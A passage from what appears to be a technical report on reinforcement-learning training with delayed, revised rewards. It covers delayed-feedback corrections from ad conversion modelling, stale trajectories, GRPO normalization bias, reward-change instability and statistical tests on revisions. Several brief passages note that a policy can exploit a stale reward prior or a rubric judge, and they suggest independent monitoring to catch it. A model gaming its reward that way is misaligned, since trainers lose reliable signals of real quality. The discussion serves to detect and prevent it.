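| Second row for purchases only | 0.8348 | 0.4079 |
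| Second row for every click | 0.8351 | 0.4562 |
| Second row for every click, reweighted (DEFER) | 0.8394 | 0.3943 |
| True labels from the start | 0.8429 | 0.3891 |

Training on new data without ever correcting its labels was worse than not training on it. Only 35% of purchases in this dataset happened within 15 minutes, so most were labelled as failures and never relabelled. On a dataset from Alibaba, where 55% happened within 15 minutes, training without corrections still improved ranking. Adding a row for every click without reweighting made the predicted probabilities on the Criteo data less accurate, as expected from the row counts.

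### Reweighting or correcting the labels

A trainer who periodically retrains on all the stored data doesn't need duplicate rows, but some recent labels will still be wrong. Suppose only 20 of the 40 eventual successes have arrived, so 80 plans currently look like failures. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, correct this with two weights:

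weight of a success = 1 / (share of eventual successes already seen)

weight of an apparent failure = chance that it is a real failure

In the example, each success counts twice and each apparent failure counts 60/80 = 0.75 times, which gives the correct totals of 40 successes and 60 failures.

To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues pretend the data ended earlier, for example a week ago, and check which cases that looked like failures then have since succeeded. Two helper models learn from these examples and supply weights for the current data. On the Criteo data, the method had a log loss of 0.3928, compared with 0.3989 for the 2014 delay model. Training took about 2 hours instead of 140.

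*Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* describes a method, ULC, that changes the labels instead. A helper model estimates the chance that each apparent failure will still succeed. In the example, that chance averages 20/80 = 0.25, so each of the 80 plans counts on average as a quarter of a success and three-quarters of a failure, and the total is again 40 successes. If the helper's probabilities are right, the average training loss equals the loss with true labels.

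ULC has an advantage over weighting when slow successes differ from fast ones. Weighting gives extra credit to successes that have already arrived, so it could bring back the bias towards quick fixes described earlier. ULC instead gives credit to cases that may still succeed. Its corrected label is the chance of success given that no success has arrived yet, which makes it very similar to a provisional reward.

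On the Criteo data, ULC closed an average of 78% of the gap in ranking accuracy between uncorrected and true labels, compared with about 48% for Yasui and colleagues' weights. The helper's ranking accuracy fell from 0.87 for the fastest fifth of late purchases to 0.78 for the slowest fifth. These tests used only stored data, so they do not show how ULC would perform in a live system.

*Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) combines the two ideas for continuous training. Its method, DEFUSE, separates immediate successes, late successes, real failures and apparent failures that will later succeed. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier weighting methods are biased because they treat the last group as real failures. However, exact weights still recover the right success rate, as the 56 and 84 in the weighting example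 show. The improvement may therefore come from handling imperfect weights better.

On Criteo data with a 30-day limit for purchases, DEFUSE closed 52% of the gap in ranking accuracy between a model with no new training and one with true labels, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. A variant that predicts fast and slow purchases separately did better on Alibaba's data, which had a one-day limit, but worse on the Criteo data. The worse result with the longer limit is a reason for caution with a six-month plan.

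#### Results in live systems, and a simple alternative

Several of these methods also worked in live tests, though the comparisons differ too much to rank them. In a 14-day test, Yasui and colleagues' version produced 31% more conversions than a model that ignored the delay, at 28% higher cost. The cost per conversion barely changed, so the main benefit was that advertisers could buy more conversions. Gu and colleagues report a conversion rate 8.5% higher than that of a model without continuous training, and Chen and colleagues report a gain of 2.28%.

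Waiting before using each example can also work well. *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) compared several corrections with a model that waited for a carefully chosen period. Across three datasets, only the paper's own method beat the best waiting period. That method trains separate predictors for results after different periods, such as one day, one week and one month, and learns which to rely on for each case. The comparison didn't include DEFER, DEFUSE or ULC, and it tested Yasui and colleagues' weights with continuous updates, which those weights were not designed for.

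For the warehouse, waiting six months for every plan would be impractical, but waiting one month for the first milestone might be practical. A trainer should test the shorter wait before building a more complicated correction.

### What carries over to plans

Methods from advertising transfer best to the model that predicts whether a plan will succeed. Like a click model, it learns to predict labels for cases it did not create. The trainer can correct the training labels with ULC's method and refit the model on the whole ledger, including plans too old to train the policy on.

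The policy is harder to retrain than a click model because it writes the plans it is trained on. A click model will keep receiving similar users and ads for some time, so a corrected label from last month is still useful. After six months of training, the policy may no longer write anything like the old warehouse plan, so the corrected reward, though accurate, may apply to a choice the policy no longer has to make.

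Counting each case the correct number of times matters for both. Suppose a GRPO trainer uses the warehouse plan on day 0 and again after each of its three results. The plan's advantages are 1.63, 1.71, 1.51 and 1.73, which add up to 6.58, almost four times the 1.73 it would have received if its outcome had been known from the start. A plan without milestones would be used only twice, so the policy would learn more from plans that produce results more often.

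Replaying every plan equally often, as DEFER does for clicks, would remove this imbalance, but the early estimates would still affect the total. If a plan trains once with a reward of 0.55 and once with its final reward of 0, the average is 0.275 instead of 0. Using only the change in advantage solves both problems. The four updates are then +1.63, +0.08, −0.20 and +0.22, for a total of 1.73. As with any corrective update, the match is only approximate in practice.

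For a trainer using GRPO, full relabelling is therefore most useful for plans not yet used in training. It also works if the trainer restores a policy checkpoint from before the plan's first update and retrains from there, though this takes a lot of compute. Otherwise, the trainer should use the change in advantage. With an algorithm like PEBBLE's, overwriting the reward is enough, because further training gradually updates the critic's old prediction.

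Repeated training can cause overfitting even when the rewards are correct. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that advertising models often overfit when they train twice on the same data. Its method reuses data from past sales but confines the extra training to a separate set of parameters, leaving the main model largely unchanged. In a live system at Alibaba, the full method raised the conversion rate by 16% during a major sale in 2022. A warehouse trainer with 100 completed plans has much less variety to learn from, so overfitting could be worse.

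Chan and colleagues also found that delay patterns change during sales, when customers' buying behaviour shifts quickly. Corrections that assume a stable delay fail during these periods. The warehouse could have the same problem in December, when a rush of orders might delay milestones for good and bad plans alike. The trainer should estimate delays from similar periods instead of applying one pattern to the whole year.

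The methods above mostly predict a single yes-or-no event, so they need to be extended for payoffs that arrive in parts. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, predict the number of purchases or other events that follow a click, each with its own delay. Their setting is closer to a plan with quarterly savings targets, though a plan's later savings may also depend on its earlier ones.

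### How old a stored trajectory can be

Language model researchers usually measure a trajectory's age, or staleness, by the number of policy updates since it was generated. Staleness arises even in ordinary training, because trainers generate new outputs while the policy is still being updated on earlier ones, and often use each batch for several updates.

Training on even slightly stale outputs can reduce accuracy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates from each batch of outputs from 4 to 16, and average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested. Yet 80% to 95% of the tokens were still close enough to what the current policy would write to pass the paper's test. At those rates, a 1,000-token plan would contain 50 to 200 tokens that failed it.

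Old trajectories can still be useful if the trainer handles them carefully. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that the usual clipping range for importance ratios, 0.8 to 1.2, discards too much signal once the policy has moved away from the stored outputs. Widening it to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning. The paper traces the remaining instability to negative updates on outputs that the current policy would not normally produce.

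When a plan's reward has fallen, the trainer should correct the policy if it still writes similar plans. If such plans have become very rare, the trainer can safely skip a further negative update, which would add risk for almost no benefit.

*RLAX* (2025) describes a large-scale training system whose trainer accepted outputs with a staleness of up to 32 in the main run. High staleness can slow learning per step, although it did not in that run. The right limit depends on the task, and *RLAX* recommends finding it with trial runs before a full experiment.

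At ten policy updates a day, the warehouse plan would make about 300 updates before its first milestone result arrived, far more than the 64 in the COPC experiments. One update a week would add up to 26 in six months, which is within the tested range only if each update changed the policy about as much as those in the experiments.

The number of updates is therefore only a rough guide, and the trainer should also measure how far the policy has moved. RLAX compares the log-probability of each token under the old and current policies. A trainer can also use the importance ratios to calculate an effective sample size:

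effective sample size = (sum of ratios)² / (sum of squared ratios)

Suppose a batch has 100 old plans, one with a ratio of 50 and the rest with ratios of 0.5. The effective sample size is only 3.9, so the plan with the ratio of 50 would dominate the update.

A reasonable starting point is to replay plans up to 32 updates old and raise the limit only if trial runs remain stable and the effective sample size stays high. The trainer should check the plans' actual ages as well as the configured limit. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) does this by reading the gaps between policy versions from its training logs.

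With frequent policy updates, most six-month outcomes will arrive too late for the trainer to replay the plans that produced them. These outcomes can still improve the policy if they are used to refit the prior. If the old plans succeeded less often than predicted, refitting lowers the provisional rewards of similar new plans. The current policy generated those new plans, so it can be trained on them immediately.

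## Keeping training stable while rewards change

Refitting the prior lets old outcomes improve the current policy, but it changes the reward of every unresolved plan at once. Milestones and final outcomes then change rewards one plan at a time. Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the same behaviour receives the same reward throughout training. A non-stationary reward breaks this assumption, which can make training noisy, push the policy in the wrong direction or, in bad cases, destroy skills the policy already had.

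### Four causes of instability

Value estimates can lag behind the reward. Suppose PPO's critic has learned to predict 0.55 for plans like the warehouse one, and a refit lowers their prior to 0.42. Until the critic adjusts, these plans get an advantage of about −0.13 even if they are as good as usual. If the critic closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each update, about a third of the error remains after ten updates. The critic is equally wrong about all such plans, so the error favours none of them on average, but it adds noise. In algorithms that pick the action with the highest estimated value, outdated estimates can lead directly to bad choices. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic.

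GRPO is more vulnerable to batches that mix reward versions. Suppose a plan with a rubric score of 0.80 keeps its prior of 0.55 from the old fitted line, while a plan with a score of 0.90 gets a prior of only 0.45 from the new line. If the trainer compares the two, training favours the plan with the lower rubric score.

Revisions also add noise. The priors in a group may differ by only a few hundredths, but a final outcome is 0 or 1, so the reward for a plan with a prior of 0.55 changes by about half a point when its outcome arrives.

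The prior becomes outdated as the policy learns which plans the judge scores highly. The outcomes that reveal this arrive late, so the trainer may have to lower many rewards at once, using evidence from plans that an older policy wrote.

Each cause has its own signs in the training logs:

| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Lagging value estimates | The critic's error jumps after a refit and falls slowly |
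| Mixed reward versions | Advantages change sign for plans with no new results |
| Noisy revisions | Updates become much larger on days when outcomes arrive |
| Stale prior | Provisional rewards rise, but an independent judge's scores do not |

### How one outcome changes a whole group

In this example, four plans for another warehouse have priors of 0.55, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55, and the company carries out the fourth. The table shows each plan's GRPO advantage on day 0 and after the fourth plan resolves. The last column averages the two possible results, weighted by the fourth plan's 55% chance of success.

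| Plan | Prior | Advantage on day 0 | If the fourth succeeds | If the fourth fails | Average after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0 | −0.57 | +0.57 | −0.06 |
| Second | 0.60 | +1.41 | −0.32 | +0.78 | +0.18 |
| Third | 0.50 | −1.41 | −0.82 | +0.36 | −0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.55 | 0 | +1.70 | −1.71 | +0.17 |

If the fourth plan succeeds, the second plan's advantage falls from +1.41 to −0.32. Training then switches from encouraging the second plan to discouraging it, even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

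The sign changes because the fourth plan's success raises the group mean from 0.55 to 0.66. Even without dividing by the standard deviation, the second plan's advantage would change from +0.05 to −0.06. That change is only noise, because a failure would have lowered the mean to 0.41 and raised the advantage to +0.19, and the average over both results is still +0.05.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes two further problems. On day 0, it turns a difference of 0.05 between priors into an advantage of 1.41, even though that difference is smaller than the standard error of a prior fitted on 100 past plans, which is about 0.11. After the result, it biases the advantage. The fourth plan was exactly average for its group, so its expected advantage should be 0, but it is +0.17. This happens because success gives an advantage of about +1.7 and failure about −1.7, so a plan that succeeds more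 than half the time has a positive expected advantage.

The bias can also go the other way. If all four plans have a 40% chance of success, the one the company carries out gets +1.73 when it succeeds and −1.73 when it fails, which averages −0.35. Training would then discourage whichever plan the company chose, although it was as good as the others.

A simple remedy is to drop the division and keep the mean of the day 0 priors as the baseline for all later results. The fourth plan's advantage becomes +0.45 if it succeeds and −0.55 if it fails, for an expected value of 0, and the second plan stays at +0.05. This avoids recomputing the group after every result, but it depends on the priors being right. If they are all 0.10 too high, plans that resolve will lose 0.10 on average while untried plans lose nothing.

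### Why the division distorts forecasts

Forecasting experiments show how much damage the division can do. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to give the probability of a yes-or-no event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The first test used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, using data from real experiments.

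The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the events happened. RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, compares each attempt with the mean of the others.

| Training method | Calibration error, simulated questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
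| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, ordinary GRPO pushed the forecasts to the highest available probability for every category with a true rate above 50%, and to the lowest for every category with a true rate below 50%. Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

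#### AlphaBet's explanation

Ye and colleagues extended this analysis to questions with several possible answers. They show that, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes training aim for a different set of probabilities:

target for an outcome ∝ true probability / (spread of scores if that outcome happens + δ)

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores that the policy's forecasts would receive, and δ is the usual small constant. The target matches the true probabilities only if the spread is the same for every outcome.

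Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the policy's forecasts lie close to 0.7. Under the Brier score, small differences between forecasts matter 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The division removes this difference in scale, and the target becomes:

(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 0.84

Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the same calculation gives a target above 0.9, so the forecasts keep moving towards 1. Levy described this mechanism for an event with a 90% chance.

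Subtracting the mean has no such effect, because it takes the same amount from every forecast in the group, whatever the outcome, and preserves the difference in scale. With *G* attempts in a group, it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/*G* without changing its direction.

The proof assumes that all forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, which isn't quite true when agents run their own searches. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes instead of making them more extreme.

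#### AlphaBet's design and results

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on events from Polymarket. On each forecast date, the agent could search a news archive, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability for every possible outcome. It made 16 attempts at each question on each date. Training compared those 16 only with each other, so it never compared early forecasts, which have less information, with later ones.

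The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better, on two sets of events that closed after the training period. These scores add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so they range from 0 to 2 and cannot be compared with DeepForecaster's.

| Version | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Several dates, with notes carried between them | 0.630 | 0.545 |
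| Several dates, starting afresh each time | 0.626 | 0.528 |

On Forecast-Dojo, training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than 14 days before an event closed, lowering the score by a further 0.072. For forecasts made in the last three days, the reduction was only 0.017. Carrying notes forward didn't help, possibly because the agent received no credit when its notes improved a later forecast.

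Ye and colleagues tested the division by training otherwise identical models with and without it. After 39 training steps, the model trained on the Brier score had a Forecast-Dojo score of 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With a logarithmic reward, the scores were 0.779 and 0.687. With both rewards, the model trained with the division did worse than the untrained model, mainly because its probabilities were too extreme. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

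Some of the gap under the Brier reward came from invalid answers. There were 121 out of 3,188 with the division and 3 without it. But a significant gap remained among valid answers alone.

The warehouse policy writes plans instead of reporting probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the bias in the group of four has a similar cause, and removing the division adds no computation. It may require a new learning rate, because the advantages will be smaller. AlphaBet's groups contained only final outcomes, so its experiments don't test groups that mix resolved and provisional rewards.

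### When changing rewards destroyed a working policy

The clearest warning comes from *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained teams of simulated agents. A small language model translated an operator's instructions into five weights for goals such as speed and avoiding collisions. These weights determined an extra reward, which was added to the task's own. The learning algorithm, QMIX, trained on a replay buffer of the last 5,000 episodes, and each stored reward still reflected the weights in force when the agents earned it.

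They compared four set-ups, training each for 100,000 episodes with five random seeds. In one, the language model set new weights before every episode. In another, the weights stayed fixed within long phases. A third smoothed the changes:

new weights = 0.2 × language model's weights + 0.8 × previous weights

The table shows average success rates on three tasks.

| Extra reward | Covering landmarks | Collecting food | Combat |
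|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Weights fixed within phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

On the landmark task, changing the weights every episode ruined a policy that would otherwise have worked, with all five seeds. The extra reward was only about 5% as large as the task's own reward, so it did not simply outweigh the original goal. On the food task, agents without the extra reward almost never succeeded, and even constantly changing weights helped a great deal. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that changing rewards are most dangerous when the policy already works fairly well, but this is still a hypothesis because there was only one task of each kind.

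They attribute the collapse to a mixture of old and new rewards in the buffer, value estimates that lagged behind the changing rewards, and a breakdown of the guarantee behind potential-based shaping. The first two explanations are more convincing, because the weights changed only between episodes and the shaping terms within each episode should still have cancelled. None of the experiments separated these causes. Recalculating the stored rewards, as PEBBLE does, would have been one way to do so.

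The collapse also depended on the algorithm. VDN is a simpler method that also uses a replay buffer. With VDN, changing the weights every episode lowered success on the landmark task only from 80.0% to 75.2%, though the results varied a lot between seeds.

Even a single change to the reward weights can do harm. In a further test, Keddouri and colleagues took a trained policy with a success rate of 80% and trained it for 5,000 more episodes with new weights, which stayed fixed throughout. Success fell to 0.5% or less for all three sets of weights they tried. They did not run a comparison that continued with the old weights, so restarting the training may have caused some of the drop.

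A language-model trainer using GRPO has no value network that can lag behind changing rewards, and it usually trains on recent outputs, so it should be less vulnerable to these changes than QMIX. The risk grows if the trainer replays old plans with the rewards they had when the policy generated them.

### When changing the reward helped

A changing reward can also improve training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction with a rubric that began with one criterion and gained another every 100 steps. The newest criterion received half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compared the stories in pairs, and each story's reward was its weighted share of wins.

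The schedule came from a test in which models trained on one criterion at a time. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Changing the reward at that point gave the policy less time to exploit any one criterion.

With a fixed rubric, the trained model's win rate against the untrained model levelled off at 55% to 65%. With the growing rubric and pairwise comparisons, it reached about 75% by step 1,300. Human judges preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

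The schedule did not always cause the improvement. The table shows the effects of the schedule and the pairwise comparisons separately, for a fiction benchmark and a set of health questions.

| Rubric and scoring | Fiction: win rate over untrained model | Health: gain over untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, direct scores | 57.5% | 8.26% |
| Growing rubric, direct scores | 55.7% | 13.40% |
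| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.60% |

With direct scores, the growing rubric didn't help on fiction but clearly helped on health questions. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to how easy the criteria are to check. A judge can give a reliable direct score for whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, but not for whether a story has a good plot.

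Several differences may explain why this reward could change safely when the one in the landmark task could not. This reward stayed fixed for 100 steps at a time, and earlier criteria kept half the weight. The policy wrote new stories at every step, and the judge compared all stories in a group under the same criteria. The method subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The tasks and algorithms differed too, so the comparison cannot show which of these features mattered most.

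Revisions to a plan's reward are harder to manage than reward changes scheduled in advance, because they arrive at irregular times, affect only some plans, and partly reflect luck. A trainer can still give them the features that are easy to build into a schedule.

### Choices for the trainer

#### Revise in batches

The trainer can apply accumulated reward revisions at fixed intervals, such as once a month, instead of as each result arrives. This gives the policy a steady target between those dates, but it also means training on rewards known to be out of date. Waiting up to a month adds little to a six-month delay, but would be hard to justify when outcomes arrive daily.

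The runs with weights fixed in phases and the growing rubric both support this approach, although neither used delayed outcomes. *RARE* describes a good way to test a particular batch. Two copies of a model started from the same checkpoint and trained for 20 steps on the same data in the same order, one with the old rubric and one with a revised rubric. An independent judge scored both every five steps, and the revised rubric led to better results for all three types of video script. A trainer could run the same comparison with old and revised plan rewards before committing the main run to the revision.

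The independent judge's scores are worth monitoring after each batch. A brief dip is normal when the target changes, but if the scores have not recovered by the next batch, the interval between batches is too short or the revisions are too large.

#### Use one reward version per update

The rule that each relabelled batch uses one version of the prior and milestone rates should apply to every update, and it should also cover the rubric and judge. Recomputing the priors and estimates takes almost no time, but a new judge has to rescore every plan in the batch, which can take a lot of compute.

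*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of this rule for training on conversations. The rubric changes from turn to turn, but all responses within a GRPO group are scored under the same one. *RRC* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for keeping the standard of comparison fixed, because gradients become noisier when it moves with the policy. Always comparing the policy's outputs with samples from one frozen model keeps the judge's standard fixed while the policy is updated.

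Neither source isolates the effect of mixing versions. A trainer can check for mixing by logging the version that produced each reward and counting how many advantages change sign without new evidence. Rankings within a group should stay the same after a batch that contains only a refit, provided the fitted line still slopes upward.

#### Compare plans at the same stage of resolution

A trainer can compare unresolved plans only with each other, and resolved plans only with other resolved plans. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, tested a similar idea on agents that answer questions by searching. They compared attempts only with others that had made the same number of searches. Before the division by the standard deviation, the ordinary advantage splits into two parts:

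ordinary advantage = advantage within the subgroup + (subgroup mean − group mean)

In the group of four plans, the second plan's −0.06 after the fourth plan succeeds is the sum of +0.05 from the comparison with the other unresolved plans and −0.11 from that success. Comparing unresolved plans only with each other removes the −0.11.

Zhu and colleagues raised average accuracy over seven question sets from 33.3% to 41.6% with one version of a small model, and from 29.2% to 40.5% with another. Ordinary GRPO training collapsed with the second version, while their method stayed stable. The full method blended comparisons within subgroups with the ordinary advantage, because small subgroups made those comparisons noisy. Using only the subgroup comparisons gave accuracies of 36.7% and 39.9% for the two versions.

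Comparing attempts only within subgroups gives the policy no direct credit for choosing a number of searches that works better, though the blending restores some of it. This credit matters less for plans, because the company mostly decides which plan to carry out, and when it resolves depends on the calendar. The bigger problem is that the fourth plan would be alone in its subgroup, so its advantage would be 0 whether it succeeded or failed, and the trainer would discard the only real outcome.

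The trainer can instead compare the fourth plan's result with those of plans for other warehouses, after subtracting each plan's prior. The fourth plan did 0.45 better than its prior. If recently resolved plans did 0.10 worse than theirs on average, its advantage is 0.55. This comparison also removes any error that affects all the priors equally. The method needs enough recent results to give a stable average, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on delayed outcomes. If outcomes average below their priors in batch after batch, the priors are too high and need refitting.

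#### Limit the size of a revision

A hard limit on revisions would create a new bias. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of success and the trainer limits each change to 0.20. Success raises its reward by 0.10, but failure lowers it by 0.20 instead of 0.90. The average revision is then +0.07 instead of 0, so training favours plans that already looked safe.

Spreading a revision over several updates avoids this. The trainer could apply a change from 0.50 to 1 in five steps of 0.10, tracking how much remains. However, this requires more updates on an ageing plan, whose importance ratio becomes less reliable with each update.

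The smoothed weights in the landmark task are the best evidence for gradual changes, but the right amount of smoothing was hard to find. In trial runs with one random seed, a weight of 0.1 on the newest values gave a final success rate of 42%, 0.2 gave 86%, 0.3 gave 57.5%, and 0.5 gave 85%. This irregular pattern may be mostly chance, so these runs are not a strong reason for trainers to use 0.2.

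Other sources recommend limiting changes to the reward but don't measure how this affects stability. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that rewrites part of a rubric during training while keeping an anchor set of criteria fixed. Its instructions cap the total reward and warn that drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that theoretical work on changing rewards commonly assumes a limit on how much they can change over time. In their own experiments, they instead limited how sharply a learned reward could differ between similar situations, and found this essential for training to work.

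Plotting the size of the updates and the total of revisions still waiting to be applied helps to set the limit. The size of the updates should not jump when outcomes arrive. If the total of waiting revisions keeps growing, the limit is too tight and the policy is falling further behind the evidence.

#### Refit the prior more slowly than the policy learns

If the line is refitted after every few outcomes, its random errors become changes in the reward. With 100 past plans, the slope has a standard error of 0.32, so frequent refitting could change rewards noticeably even when the plans have not changed. Refitting less often gives the policy time to learn from one version of the reward and lets the trainer collect more outcomes before the next.

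Refitting less often gives the policy more time to exploit a stale prior. In Motwani and colleagues' tests on single criteria, overall quality started to fall within 100 steps, which a trainer making ten updates a day would reach in ten days. No published experiment appears to compare fast and slow refitting for delayed outcomes, so the best interval is unknown. A reasonable approach is to refit on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter, and sooner if the training curves show trouble.

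A gap between the provisional reward and an independent measure is the most useful warning that the prior is stale. In the fiction experiments with a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum while the win rate showed no consistent improvement. Another sign was a larger drop in entropy, which measures how varied the policy's outputs are. Entropy ended at 73% of its starting value with the fixed rubric and at 93% with the growing one. Low entropy alone doesn't prove that the prior is stale, since a policy can also become more consistent by finding a better way to plan.

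Before refitting, the trainer should check whether the judge, rather than the policy, has changed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring a fixed, varied set of responses throughout training to check that the criteria are still applied the same way. If scores on a fixed set of old plans change, the judge is applying the rubric differently, and the trainer should restore the old judge or rescore the ledger. If those scores stay the same, but new plans score higher without better milestone results, the prior needs refitting.

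## Checking the revisions and how an agent could exploit them

A reviewer can run several tests on the rewards in the ledger, some before final outcomes arrive. If each estimate is the correct probability of success given the evidence so far, the revisions must follow certain rules. A violation points to a mistake in the prior, the milestone rates or the data.

### The average revision

Sound revisions average zero at every stage, because any change the trainer could expect should already be in the estimate. At month one, for example, estimates for the 62% of warehouse plans expected to meet the first milestone rise from 0.55 to 0.71, and the rest fall to 0.29, leaving the average at 0.55.

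With 100 independent plans, the average revision at month one has a standard error of about 0.02. If only half of the plans meet the milestone, the average is −0.05, which is hard to attribute to chance.

A steady downward drift usually means the prior is too high, for instance because training has inflated the rubric scores. If the true success rate is 42%, the average revision at month one is only −0.02, because the milestone is fairly weak evidence, and the remaining −0.11 comes later. A reviewer with 100 plans could easily miss the problem at month one, but the total fall of 0.13 by month six is about 2.6 standard errors.

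An average of −0.05 at month one suggests a different problem. An inflated prior could explain it only if the true success rate were about 25%. More likely, the milestone has become harder for good and bad plans alike, as it might during a December rush.

The average revision must include abandoned plans, since leaving them out hides failures. The reviewer should also group plans only by facts known before the revision. Rewards for plans that eventually succeed rise from 0.55 to 1 even if every estimate was sound, so grouping plans by outcome always produces a drift.

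### Predictable revisions

Revisions can average zero and still be predictable, for example if high estimates tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. A regression can detect this:

revision = intercept + slope × estimate before the revision

If the estimates are sound, the slope of revision against estimate is zero. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise further. Raw rubric scores would fail this test badly. The fitted line from score to outcome has a slope of 0.5, so the change from score to outcome, plotted against score, has a slope of −0.5.

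He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used this slope in *Martingale Score* to study how six language models revise their beliefs while reasoning. The models worked on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept research papers, and a judge model rated the belief they expressed at each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so the models tended to move further in the direction of their first opinion. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores.

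In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models chose laboratory experiments and received the results in rounds. They made the opposite error, changing their beliefs too much in response to new data. The difference may come from the tasks, since the models in the first study mostly reasoned without new evidence. A trainer who asks a language model to revise a plan's estimate can't assume which way it will err.

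Random error in the ratings can make a sound judge look as if it overreacts. If a judge happens to rate a plan too high, its next rating will probably be lower. In a simulation, Akke and colleagues added such errors to the beliefs of a perfectly rational agent and got a slope of −0.035. They remove the effect by bringing in the rating from one stage earlier:

corrected slope = covariance(revision, earlier rating) / covariance(current rating, earlier rating)

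The random error in the earlier rating is unrelated to the errors in the revision, so it doesn't distort the result. The corrected slope for the rational agent was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The language models still overreacted after the correction.

The corrected slope shows whether a judge misreads evidence. But the policy trains on the noisy ratings, so the trainer should also reduce the noise, for example by averaging several ratings.

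### The movement test

Sound estimates also have a predictable amount of movement. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that if an estimate eventually resolves to 0 or 1, then:

expected sum of squared revisions = initial estimate × (1 − initial estimate)

The right-hand side measures the initial uncertainty. To see why the two sides match, take one revision from *p* to *q*. If *q* averages *p*, then:

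average of (*q* − *p*)² = average of *q*² − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*) − average of *q*(1 − *q*)

The expected squared revision therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so the falls over the whole path add up to the initial uncertainty.

For the warehouse plan, the initial uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.25. The squared revisions along its path of 0.55, 0.71, 0.50 and 1 sum to 0.16² + 0.21² + 0.50² = 0.32, or 0.31 with unrounded estimates. The sum for a single plan can easily exceed 0.25. A plan that meets both milestones has a sum of 0.07 if it succeeds and 0.71 if it fails. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a single path that starts at 0.50, a sum above about 2.07 would be evidence of unsound estimates at the 5% level.

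An average of 0.31 over many plans would be a problem. If plans that miss the first milestone get no further update until month six, the sum in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.20. The average over 100 plans then has a standard error of about 0.02, so 0.31 would be about three standard errors too high.

The test also works on unfinished plans if the reviewer compares their squared revisions with the fall in uncertainty so far. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the usual normal approximation only when the squared revisions in the data add up to at least 3, which would take about 12 completed warehouse plans.

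Too much movement in the estimates suggests that the trainer overreacts to news, perhaps by counting overlapping milestones as independent. That mistake pushes some estimates too high and others too low, so the average revision can stay near zero and hide it. Too little movement suggests that the trainer underreacts. For comparison, Augenblick and Rabin studied forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found 20% more movement than sound estimates would produce.

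The two errors can also occur together. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A reviewer should therefore test minor progress reports separately from major milestones.

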